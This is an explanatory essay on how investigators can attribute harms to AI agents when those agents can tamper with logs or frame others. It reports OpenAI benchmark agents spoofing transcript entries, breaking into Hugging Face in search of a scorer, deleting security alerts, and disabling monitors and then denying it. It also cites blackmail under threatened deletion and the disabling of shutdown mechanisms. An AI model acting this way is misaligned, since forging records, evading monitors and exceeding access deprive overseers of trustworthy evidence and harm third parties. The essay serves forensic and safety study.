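# Evidence tampering, framing and concealment by AI systems, and the standard of proof for blaming them

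## What an investigation has to prove, and why this suspect is different

Attribution means establishing who or what caused a harm, and whether that party caused it knowingly. Investigators have long practice at this with shootings, plane crashes and computer break-ins, but far less when the suspect is an AI system. The young field that studies such cases is called AI forensics, which is confusing because the phrase has mostly meant the use of AI by investigators, for instance to sort seized files or spot odd network traffic. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) describes that older work as treating the AI system as a trusted assistant and not as a source of evidence. In *Towards AI Forensics* (2020), Schneider and Breitinger asked instead whether an AI system caused a confirmed incident, and why. According to *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), investigators still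 often do not know which traces of an AI system to look for, and there is no established way to analyze many of the traces they do find.

Blaming the wrong suspect could do great harm. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises run for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Officials and analysts played the US president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, with no known culprit. The players saw an attack by China as an act of war that would call for moves to pre-empt China around Taiwan, whereas a rogue AI agent would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. A government could not do both. Players also asked for a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack. Attribution was bound to come up because the scenario was written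 around an unattributed attack, but the conflict between the two responses is a real finding. An AI agent is also a realistic suspect, since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The assumption that most records are honest

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin gives the example of Bill, an office worker who finds that a spreadsheet has vanished from his computer. Network records show that the computer of his supervisor, Susan, deleted it the evening before. Susan says she did nothing. She may be lying or forgetful, someone may have tricked her into deleting the file, or someone may have been posing as her. These possibilities all raise doubts about Susan's role, but nobody in the story doubts the network records.

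An ordinary inquiry can usually assume that some records are intact. A human culprit may doctor a record or two, but he will not know about all of them, or will lack the time or the passwords to change them, so the intact records expose the doctored ones. That assumption is weaker for a capable AI agent, because its operator may have given it write access to many of the places where its actions are recorded. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026), researchers gave six agents email accounts, persistent files and unrestricted shell access (the ability to run commands on a machine at will), and let twenty colleagues interact with them for two weeks. The experiment ran on a chat server, not critical infrastructure, but it gives an idea of how much access people will hand over. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, plans for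 the AI system as an untrusted insider, a computer security term for a party with legitimate access whose loyalty nobody should take for granted.

Unlike a human suspect, an AI model may also change between the act and the examination, because its developer can update or retire it without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that an outside investigator then has no way to verify that the model under examination is the one that did the harm. They want a timestamped, verifiable link between an observed behaviour and the exact version and configuration that produced it, but providing such a link is not yet an established capability.

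Investigators do have one large advantage with an AI suspect that they lack with a human one. They can run it again, in the same situation or with one detail changed, and watch what it does. This works only if someone kept the transcript (the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and their outputs) and a copy of the files it was working on, and if the suspect behaves under examination as it did before.

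### Who acted, on whose instruction, and with what knowledge

People who ask whether "the AI did it" tend to conflate three questions: which system or person performed the acts, whether that party acted on its own or on someone's instruction, and whether it knew the acts were unwanted.

Lin makes a similar distinction for cyberattacks, which investigators can attribute to a machine, to the human who pressed the keys, or to the party ultimately responsible. In his example, the attack on a US military computer comes from a machine in Arkansas that belongs to an 84-year-old woman. The man controlling it is in Greece. He is a Chinese citizen in a Russian crime group whose head is friends with a Russian intelligence officer. "Who did it?" has several true answers in this case, and which one matters depends on what the person asking wants to do. With an AI agent, there may be no human at the keys,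 and the machine that sent the traffic may also be the party that chose to send it.

An investigation also has to ask whether the AI was following instructions, since it may have chosen little of what it did. Anthropic (2026), in a study of misbehaviour by AI agents in simulations, separates harmful compliance, where the model follows a user's harmful request, from agentic misalignment, where the model pursues motives of its own. In a case of compliance, the user is mainly to blame. Instructions can also reach an agent by less visible routes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the data used to adjust the model, corrupted the documents it consults, or slipped instructions into the text it reads (a prompt injection). A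 model update or a weak check on transactions could also be to blame. They insist that investigators also consider the null hypothesis that nobody attacked anything and the model did harm while working as built.

Whether an investigator can settle the matter depends on what it has access to. In the paper's fictional case, the developer has the model and its training data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm has only its own logs and the assistant's recorded actions, and can show only that the suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The regulator sees inputs and outputs, and cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in what somebody fed it. The confidence levels are the paper's own, but real inquiries face the same awkward problem that the party best placed to explain the act is the company that built the AI under suspicion.

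A harmful act by an AI system is misalignment if the system knew the act went against what its developer or user wanted, and a mistake if it didn't know. Shah and colleagues' example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that causes an outage by overloading a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. If the agent had known about the line and known that its operators would object, the same overload would be misalignment, even though the physical damage and most of the logs could be identical.

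The remedy depends on why the model acted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, discusses a model that deletes the code meant to monitor it. A simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough if the model was confused, perhaps trying to make the system faster, but a model that meant to escape monitoring will find a way around it.

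The post lists ten alarming acts for which closer study turned up benign causes. In one, models working through mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told not to. The behaviour disappeared once the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over finishing the problems. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs when faced with deletion. The rate fell to 18% after the experimenters removed one line of the prompt that urged it to think about its ability to continue pursuing its goals. The list is good evidence that a bad act does not establish a bad motive. But 18% is still a high rate of blackmail, and the cases were chosen to make the point, so the list is weak evidence of how often the motive is innocent.

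*Model Incrimination*, the conference paper behind the post, proposes reading a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting) for hypotheses, then changing the situation to see which hypothesis predicts the result. In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to save a small software change, but a check blocked it because of many old errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check and left errors unfixed. If it did this because it was reluctant to do the work, it should bypass the check less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. The investigators then asked whether the model knew the user would disapprove. They reasoned that a model with something to hide would choose a narrow review of its work over a broad one, but it never showed that preference. They found good evidence of laziness but no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they admit that the model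 may have recognised the test or not understood the choice.

A deeper dispute concerns what "knew" can mean here. Shah and colleagues use the word very broadly, to cover both a bias that training has made instinctive and a case where a model honestly believes its developer is wrong and the harmful act is good. That is sensible for engineers, who have to guard against all of these, but the narrower test of acting against a known wish is easier to defend when assigning blame. Even the narrow test assumes that a model has one view of the matter, and the warning-shot post concedes that one part of a model may drive an act while another part registers disapproval of it. The post therefore treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across many situations, and does not address the model's inner life. That seems workable, but it means that a finding of knowledge always rests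 on a pattern of behaviour, which a single catastrophe may not provide.

### A payment system goes down

Suppose a national payment system stops working and the sequence of commands rules out a malfunction, so someone or something brought it down deliberately. Five parties had access to it.

- An AI agent that the operator had deployed to run parts of the system.
- A second AI model, from another developer, that worked alongside it.
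- Two human administrators.
- An intruder with stolen credentials.

Calling the agent "guilty" will mean that it performed the acts, did so on its own initiative, and knew they were unwanted. If an administrator told it to perform them, the administrator is the culprit. Even if the agent ran the commands deliberately, it may have mistakenly believed it was carrying out an authorised drill. We set the prior, the probability of guilt before anyone weighs the evidence, at 20%. That figure is a placeholder and still needs to be justified.

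Four abilities affect how far investigators can trust the evidence. A suspect that can write to the logs can change the record of its own conduct. One that holds credentials can act under another's name, which is why *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) asks developers to record how an agent got access to each tool, whether from the user, from the developer, or through an account it created itself. A suspect in contact with other agents can pass work on to them. Access to the investigators' own tools may be the easiest to overlook. An inquiry of this size would probably use AI to read the logs. The older forensic literature treats the investigators' assistant as trusted, but here the assistant could be the suspect or a copy of it.

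Being able to do something is not evidence of having done it. The administrators could also alter logs, and did so lawfully every week. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the same distinction between capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and alignment evaluations, which have to determine whether it will misbehave. Access makes a party a suspect. Beyond that, it mainly affects how far investigators can rely on everything else they find.

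### How far a piece of evidence should move a suspicion

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so the agent's 20% becomes 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the suspect is guilty, divided by how probable it is if the suspect is innocent.

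Suppose the log shows that the shutdown command used the agent's credential, and that the chance of finding this entry is 90% if the agent is guilty. If the agent is innocent, the chance depends on who sent the command. The intruder might well have used the agent's credential, say 60% of the time, but the second model and the two administrators would almost never have done so. For simplicity, we ignore the mistaken drill and divide the other 80% of the prior equally among these four suspects. The chance of finding the entry if the agent is innocent is then the average of 60%, 0, 0 and 0, which is 15%. The likelihood ratio is 90/15 = 6. The prior odds of guilt are 1/4, so the posterior odds are 6 × 1/4 = 1.5, a probability of 60%.

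The remaining 40% now falls entirely on the intruder, the only other suspect left. An entry that is six times as probable if the agent is guilty as if it is innocent is only one and a half times as probable if the agent is guilty as if the intruder is. Schneider and Breitinger take a similar approach, asking how likely a given AI suspect was to make the observed decisions compared with other models. But they compare only models, which would leave out the intruder here.

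Every number in the calculation is based on the assumption that nobody tampered with the log. If a guilty agent could have deleted the entry, the 90% figure is too high. If an administrator could have added it, the figure of zero is too low. Correcting either figure lowers the ratio, and at a ratio of 1 the entry would not help investigators decide whether the agent was guilty.

The posterior probability required depends on the decision. Smith and colleagues' players found some steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Blaming a suspect requires stronger evidence. Common-law courts have three familiar standards of proof. The balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence, is the usual standard in civil cases and requires a claim to be more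 likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence is a stricter standard that American courts apply to certain civil matters, including fraud in many states. Criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts generally avoid fixing a number for the two higher standards, but on any reading a posterior of 60% would meet only the balance of probabilities, and it would leave a two-in-five chance that the intruder was the culprit.

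## Deleting, altering and forging the record of one's own actions

Like any log entry, the one that implicated the agent in the payment-system case depended on a chain of steps. An agent issues a command, software detects it and writes an entry, the entry is stored, and an investigator reads it days later. The chain can break at any step, and what investigators can still recover depends on where it broke.

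### How a record fails

The simplest way a record fails is that nobody logs the event. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) faced this problem in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which examined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their main sources were about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of a message board that the agents had set up. Some agents also swapped files through outside services, which the copy did not cover. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. Tested against known times, the method had a median error of 12 seconds, but the worst error was about nine hours. An error that large would be a serious problem in an inquiry where blame depends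 on the order of two commands.

A record can also be false from the moment it is captured. If the suspect interferes with the input to the logging software, the software can work as designed and still record a command that never ran or a result that was never returned. Protecting the stored log afterwards doesn't correct the false entry.

Someone may later alter or delete a true entry, which is what most people think of as tampering. This requires access to where the entry is stored.

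Crashes and resets also delete entries by accident. OpenAI's agents worked in containers (isolated software environments), and when a container reset, recent activity vanished from both the transcript and the agent's memory. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets left them without a record of 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the message board. One agent found messages that it had sent but could not remember sending. Operators can also destroy evidence while making sensible repairs. On 6 July, two days before the main board appeared, OpenAI replaced a compromised system with a fresh copy, which it says erased every message that earlier agents had left on a board there.

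It matters a great deal whether a suspect can rewrite past log entries or only falsify future ones. An agent that can falsify only future entries has to prepare before it acts, and those preparations are logged before the falsification begins. If the agent can also rewrite past entries, it can remove the record of its preparations.

There is also usually more than one copy of the record. An agent may delete a file in its workspace that lists its commands, while the operator's system has recorded the same commands separately. If the operator's copy is the one people will rely on, the deletion removes nothing of value and adds an entry to that copy showing that the agent deleted a log. In the payment case, investigators should find out which copies the agent could write to before asking whether it wrote to any of them.

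### The attack on Hugging Face

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. An estimated 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way, which the benchmark's makers did not intend. These impossible tasks seem to have caused much of the trouble. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from the hardest 22%.

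About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cyber safeguards switched off for the test.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they could all fetch software from the same internal repository. Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 found that it could leave messages there and asked for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the repository as a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

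Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so any of them could produce the right answer without breaking into anything. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, which led them to believe that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

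Instead, they spent days on a problem that did not exist. They called an agent "poisoned" if its transcript already showed an improperly obtained flag. One poisoned agent, PHASEONE[big] (the investigators redacted part of its name), had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. It handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to swap the target program for an easier one, some tried to learn how the scorer worked or interfere with it, and others tried to falsify their transcripts. Several risked or ended their own runs to test an idea that could help only the other agents.

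The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search for information about the scorer. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day the agents got into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. In a classification the investigators ran on the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, 97 had shown interest in the scorer. The classification was not carefully checked, but it fits the rest of the evidence. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process killed them, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the rest.

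OpenAI did not know any of this at the time. According to Forlini, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, it found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

The agents, however, often wrote that the attack was out of scope. Wijk and colleagues saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. By the definition used here, this was misalignment and not a mistake, although the agents' instructions and the broken tasks contributed a lot to it.

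### What the agents did to their transcripts

At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Looser estimates, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, came to about 50%. More than 15% of PHASEONE[big]'s assignments concerned such work.

The agents managed to falsify new transcript entries. A transcript normally shows each tool call (the agent's request to run a command or use a program) followed by its result. Between 9 and 11 July, agents first added false text to a result, then suppressed the real result, and finally made the transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least a dozen agents worked on these techniques, and nearly a hundred copied them. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed REAL and then paused, but the transcript shows SPOOFTEST and no pause.

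At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain spoofed actions of this kind. All the spoofing found was small in scale, and the cases were obvious tests. The investigators also looked for subtler forgeries and for agents that had spoofed many actions to achieve something, and found neither. An agent could not use spoofing to read anything that the transcript did not also show, and the steps to set it up were visible.

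The figure of 96 is best read as a minimum, because the automated search that produced it missed several cases the investigators already knew about, including one by the board's founder. More worryingly, they learned of the successful spoofing only on their third visit to OpenAI, after they had spent four days on the premises, searched their transcripts for deception and submitted two versions of their report. This was not simply carelessness, since they had been working with only about 285 transcripts, which covered perhaps 30% of the relevant activity. Still, capable people with unusually good access had analysed the evidence for days without knowing that the suspects could forge parts of it.

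The 7% is also a share of the agents that used the message board, many of which had impossible tasks and believed that a grader would read their transcripts, so it is not an estimate of how often AI agents tamper in ordinary work.

The investigators found no case of an agent successfully rewriting past entries. Spoofing could not help an agent that was already poisoned, because the damning entry was in the past. Many of these agents edited or deleted the logs they could reach, though they usually understood that these were local copies. One noted that the log it could modify was "Not source of truth". Some tampered with the logs anyway in case it helped. Others hoped to trigger a container reset, which would have wiped recent entries, but there is no sign that any of them managed it.

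This is not certain, for two reasons. A successful reset would have erased some of the evidence of itself, so the investigators rely partly on the agents' long run of failures shown on the message board and on the absence of any partly successful attempts. The inquiry also stopped at 13 July, and OpenAI has said that agents compromised more of its infrastructure in the following days. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board, but cannot rule it out.

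*Raport alarmant*, from the Romanian news outlet Digi24, says that OpenAI acknowledged in late August that its models had sometimes tried to delete or falsify their activity history, without success. The independent findings match this account for deletion, but the account seems too generous about falsification unless "success" means getting a better score, since at least 96 transcripts contain false results.

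### Whom the agents were trying to fool

In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' written reasoning about altering transcripts was about tricking the automated scorer, not people. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face, but mostly when a check blocked their next step. Reasoning about hiding from humans was rare and weak. In two of the strongest examples, one agent attached a bland description to malicious code it submitted to Hugging Face, and another wondered whether to keep a method off the board in case heavy use led someone to fix the weakness. OpenAI's scans for severe deception had found nothing notable but were still under way.

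Forlini calls the attack on Hugging Face an elaborate cover-up. That is fair only if one adds that the agents were trying to hide their actions from a grading program, which never checked. It would be wrong to describe the attack as hundreds of AI agents hiding a crime from investigators.

I think the rarity is fairly reassuring if the agents were writing candidly, and there are signs that they were. They discussed cheating, stolen credentials and sabotage openly. They showed no interest in manipulating their chain of thought, and one seemed to assume that nobody logged it. Agents that frank would probably have mentioned human investigators more often if they had been worried about them. But the searches relied on AI analysts that ran on one of the models involved, and they could have missed a handful of serious cases in 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also redact the report. The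 investigators admit that they were conscious of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their conclusions.

A forged result misleads a person reading the logs just as well as it misleads a scorer, whatever the agent's purpose. But the purpose matters a lot for predicting what the agent will do in another setting. Forlini describes the episode as an extended form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in a way its trainers did not intend. An agent with that habit has a reason to falsify whatever its grader reads. This does not show that it would try to deceive an accident inquiry, but if it came to see the inquiry as another grader, it would have a reason to do so and would already know how.

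### Other cases of covering tracks

*OpenAI's New AI Deleted the Evidence of Its Own Hacking*, a blog post by Moth, describes an earlier case from the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's February 2026 document on the model's abilities and risks. During a hacking test, the model set off a security alert. It then used a leaked credential to get into the system that collected such alerts, and deleted the ones about itself. OpenAI's researchers reportedly called this "realistic but unintended tradecraft". If Moth's second-hand account is right, the model removed past entries from a record that other people relied on, which the Hugging Face agents never managed to do. That makes this case seem more alarming, but the model's job in the test was to behave like an intruder, which includes deleting alerts.

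The evidence from outside the test environment is less clear. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics firm, studied OpenAI agents that had collected data from 55 government and institutional websites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The agents had opened private accounts on a website-scanning service and used temporary email addresses. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* says that the agents erased records. Digi24 says that the temporary mailboxes were gone after 48 hours, which may just be how such mailboxes work. *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that the firm could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate. According to Yeni Şafak, the agents may only have been working around the constraints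 of a test.

Because records were missing, Asymmetric could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data. It would have faced the same uncertainty if the agents had been hiding their actions on purpose.

An agent can also prevent a record from being made by switching off the system that would make it. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes two such cases from October 2026. In one, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol had instructions not to send messages on a workplace chat app. While repairing a testing system, it took that instruction as permission to turn off safety alerts meant for OpenAI's security team. In the other, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the human programmer that it had not. OpenAI had also seen several agents launch software with monitoring off. The company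 is still trying to determine whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring, and says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

Incidents at Anthropic show another way intent can be hard to judge. Its models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. A model in that position might delete a real company's log while believing that neither the log nor the company was real. METR has agreed to investigate these incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period in which they happened, which should help it avoid the problem of the 13 July cut-off.

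In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) judges from recent incidents that current AI systems are still relatively bad at hiding what they do. The incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning, logs and other records, and in one OpenAI case a monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes. Hugging Face was also able to reconstruct about 17,600 of its attackers' actions (Schneier on Security, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). These incidents are decent evidence about the typical agent but weaker evidence about the agents that hide best, because the sample includes only incidents that somebody noticed. Rein advises treating the transcripts of a possibly hostile system as untrusted input, and protecting the systems that record and display them as carefully as any other security-critical equipment.

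### What tampering leaves behind, and what it proves

Preparation is often the easiest trace to find. The Hugging Face agents could not set up their spoofing without the transcript recording it, and their experiments sometimes went wrong. On 9 July, seven agents stopped running within five minutes, more than in any other five minutes of the surrounding 16 hours. Right afterwards, another agent warned the board to stop a risky experiment. Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that the experiment caused the agents to stop, but such a cluster is worth investigating.

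Investigators can also look for false entries by checking whether the commands in a transcript had the effects they should have had, because forging one line is much easier than making everything that follows consistent with it. The command that should have paused returned at once. In another test, the transcript showed a command that should have created a file, but no file appeared.

Gaps in a record are the weakest evidence of tampering. Most of the transcripts in the Hugging Face inquiry were incomplete, and resets and truncation seem to explain much of the missing material. A gap becomes suspicious when it falls exactly around the harmful act and the rest of the record is complete, but even then there may be another cause. For example, an outage that broke a payment system could also have broken its logging.

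If the traces do establish that an agent deliberately falsified a record, that is good evidence that it expected a reader of the true record to object. One of the Hugging Face agents considered deleting the record of the moment when it first saw its flag. It asked itself whether this was ethical and noted that an edit would probably be detectable. An agent that thought its cheating was allowed would probably not have reasoned this way.

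But the inference applies only to what the agent was hiding. The effort to falsify transcripts shows that the agents knew they had obtained their flags improperly. It is little evidence of what they thought about breaking into Hugging Face. The investigators had to use other reasoning for that, such as one agent's remark that the user had authorised only the target server. In the payment case, an intruder might have shut the system down on the same night that the agent falsified an entry to hide that it had skipped a tedious security check. The tampering would be deliberate, but it would not be evidence of who caused the outage.

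The weight of tampering as evidence of guilt therefore depends on how often innocent agents tamper. Suppose investigators can prove that the agent falsified something that night but cannot tell what, and that a guilty agent would do this 35% of the time. If an innocent agent would do it 7% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 35/7 = 5, and this evidence alone raises the probability of guilt from the prior of 20% to 56%. If an innocent agent would do it 20% of the time, the ratio is 1.75 and the probability rises to 30%. The 7% comes from the Hugging Face transcripts and is probably too high for an agent doing routine work with no scorer to fool. The right figure for an agent that helps to run a payment system is unknown.

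Recovering the original entry would help far more than proving that someone removed it. If the entry turns out to be the shutdown command, the skipped security check no longer explains the deletion. The shutdown could still have been a mistake, though. An agent that believed it was carrying out an authorised drill might discover its error when the payments stopped, and delete the entry then. The deletion would show that the agent knew afterwards that the shutdown was unwanted, but misalignment requires that it knew at the time. Preparations made before the shutdown, such as a false entry to replace the real one, would be much harder to explain as a mistake discovered later.

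## Making someone else look responsible

Framing means producing evidence that points to an innocent person, organisation or model. Deleting records leaves investigators with too little evidence, whereas framing gives them an apparent culprit, so they may stop looking. Framing also needs less access than tampering. An agent that logs in as someone else doesn't have to alter the log, because a logging system that works correctly will record the agent's actions under the other user's name.

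### Accounts and the people behind them

When a server records that an administrator logged in at 02:14, it has checked only that somebody presented her password or key. The entry is accurate even if a thief presented it. Other digital traces have the same limit. A network address identifies a connection, a serial number identifies a machine, and a digital signature identifies a key. To link any of these to a person, investigators need further facts, such as who had the laptop that night and who else knew the password.

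AI agents make this step harder because people lend them their accounts. An administrator who wants an agent to tidy up a server may let it use a session she has already opened, and the server then logs the agent's commands under her name. Facts that would once have counted against her now do little to distinguish her from the agent. The commands came from her laptop and resembled her earlier work, but the agent also works from her laptop and may have read that work. An alibi does less to clear her too, since she could have given the agent its instructions the evening before and been asleep when it ran the commands. The log entry would be the same whether she typed the command, she told the agent to run it, the agent ran it on its own initiative, or an intruder took over her session.

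The gap also exists when the account openly belongs to an AI. AI Investigations, an online collection of case files and guidance for people who look into AI incidents, describes a case from February 2026. An agent built on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used charting tool. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent researched him and published a post attacking him under its own persona. It was clear which account was behind the post, but as of June 2026 nobody had reliably identified the person who deployed the agent, and people still disputed how far it had acted on its own. Someone who wanted to attack the maintainer and avoid blame could have produced much the same public record by posing as an AI agent acting on its own.

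### Framing an administrator

Suppose the investigators of the payment system find a trace that points to one of the two administrators. The shutdown command came from a session opened with her key, on her workstation. If she shut the system down, the probability of finding such a trace is 0.8, since a careful culprit might have avoided leaving it. If the agent shut it down and could not have forged the trace, the trace would be a coincidence with a probability of perhaps 0.01. The likelihood ratio in favor of her being responsible rather than the agent is 0.8/0.01 = 80, which would normally be very strong evidence.

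If a guilty agent would forge this trace 30% of the time, the probability of finding it when the agent is guilty rises from 0.01 to about 0.3, and the ratio falls to 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. A forensic examiner would still describe the trace in the same words.

The table below shows the effect on all five suspects. Each starts at 20%, as before, and any suspect who could not forge the trace gets the coincidence figure of 0.01.

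| Suspect | Nobody could forge the trace | The agent would forge it 30% of the time | The agent and the intruder would each forge it 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The administrator it points to | 95% | 71% | 56% |
| The AI agent | 1% | 27% | 21% |
| The intruder | 1% | 1% | 21% |
| The second model | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| The other administrator | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the middle column, a trace that points to the administrator raises the probability that the agent is guilty from 20% to 27%. This happens because the trace nearly eliminates the three suspects who could not have produced it, and part of their probability shifts to the agent. The administrator is still the most likely culprit, but a 71% chance that she did it is far from proof beyond reasonable doubt, whereas the case against her would have looked conclusive in the first column.

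The 30% is only an illustration, as nobody has measured how often an AI system would do this. It is also rather high for a trace against one particular person, because the agent would have to try to frame someone, choose her, and do it competently. If it would frame somebody 30% of the time but was equally likely to pick any of the other four parties, the figure for her would be about 7.5% and the ratio would be about 11. A figure of 30% makes sense only if she is the obvious choice, for instance because the agent already works in her session. Investigators should therefore find out whose credentials the agent could use before deciding how much weight to give a trace against any of those people.

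They should also be careful about adding further evidence. Suppose they learn that the administrator had recently quarrelled with her employer. Motive normally supports a trace because the two have separate origins, but an agent that reads the company's email might have chosen to frame her because of the quarrel. A second trace also adds almost nothing to the first if whoever held her key could have made both, and would have made both or neither. If the two traces were independent and each had a ratio of 80, their combined ratio would be 6,400.

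### Framing an outsider: the 2018 Winter Olympics

An outside attacker is easy to blame, because real attacks are common and a criminal group is unlikely to come forward to deny involvement. People, not AI, carried out the best-documented example of such framing. In February 2018, malicious software called Olympic Destroyer hit computer systems at the Winter Games in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* (2018) describes the discovery a month later that the software's makers had inserted forged code to implicate hackers linked to North Korea.

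Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags* reports early suspicion of Russia, which had a motive because of the doping ban on its athletes, as well as attributions to China and North Korea. SecurityWeek adds that the security firm Intezer had found code that suggested a Chinese link. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed*, published on 14 February 2018, concluded that code similarities had yielded many leads but no conclusive attribution, and that this mixture might itself be a sign of a false flag.

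The strongest clue pointed to Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Microsoft's standard programming tools add a hidden block of data, known as the Rich header, to the programs they build, listing the tools and versions used. Securelist's *The devil’s in the Rich header*, an analysis by the Russian security firm Kaspersky, reports that the header in the part of Olympic Destroyer that wiped files was identical to one in earlier Lazarus software. The two programs also erased files in a similar way, though the analysts thought this a weak link by itself.

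Kaspersky said, in a statement quoted by Security Affairs, that the header was a 100% match with known Lazarus components and did not overlap with any other file the firm had ever seen. The match only rules out coincidence, because anyone with a sample of the Lazarus software could copy the header. Someone trying to frame Lazarus would gain most from copying a feature found only in its software.

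According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic false flag*, researchers tentatively concluded from the clue that this was another Lazarus operation. They looked again because the motive and some of the methods they found at the affected site in South Korea did not fit the group. In Securelist's more flattering account, the match seemed "too good to be true" from the day it was discovered. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, and the first is the more useful warning because it suggests that a good forgery fooled competent analysts for a while.

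The forgery failed because the copied header did not match the rest of the program. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolset from the 1990s, but the program referred to a component that did not exist when that version came out. The program's opening instructions were also of a kind only the 2010 version produces. When the analysts rebuilt a nearly identical program with the 2010 tools, they got a completely different header.

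They also found a second version of the wiper with an apparently genuine header. Its timestamp was less than two hours after the attack on hotels near the Games, and the wiper's makers had removed a one-hour delay before shutdown. Securelist's explanation is that the makers were in a hurry and forgot to add the fake header. Timestamps can be faked too, so this is supporting evidence, and the proof is the mismatch inside the first version.

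Showing that someone framed Lazarus removes the evidence against Lazarus, but it doesn't establish who did it, only that they wanted Lazarus blamed. SecurityWeek discusses the possibility that Russian hackers were retaliating for an earlier attempt by Lazarus to pin an operation on Russians. That is plausible, but a third party could also have exploited a known feud.

The later case against Russian military intelligence, the GRU, relied on different evidence. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of the 2018 Olympics Cyberattack* (2019) describes how Michael Matonis, an analyst at the security firm FireEye, traced the servers behind an infected document used in the Olympic operation. He found a connection to an internet domain linked to the 2016 intrusions into American state election systems, which US prosecutors had already blamed on the GRU. In October 2020, the US Justice Department charged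 six GRU officers over a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer. The British government said on the same day that the GRU had tried to disguise itself as North Korean and Chinese hackers. No court has tested the charges, but a pattern of servers used over several years is much harder to fake than a header, because a forger would have had to control those servers or plan the frame years ahead.

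Rid and Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) divides attribution into layers. Analysts ask how the attack worked at the tactical layer, what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could mount it at the operational layer, and who was responsible and why at the strategic layer. The header was a tactical clue, and Kaspersky went back to check it because it didn't fit the attackers' methods and motive, which belong to the higher layers.

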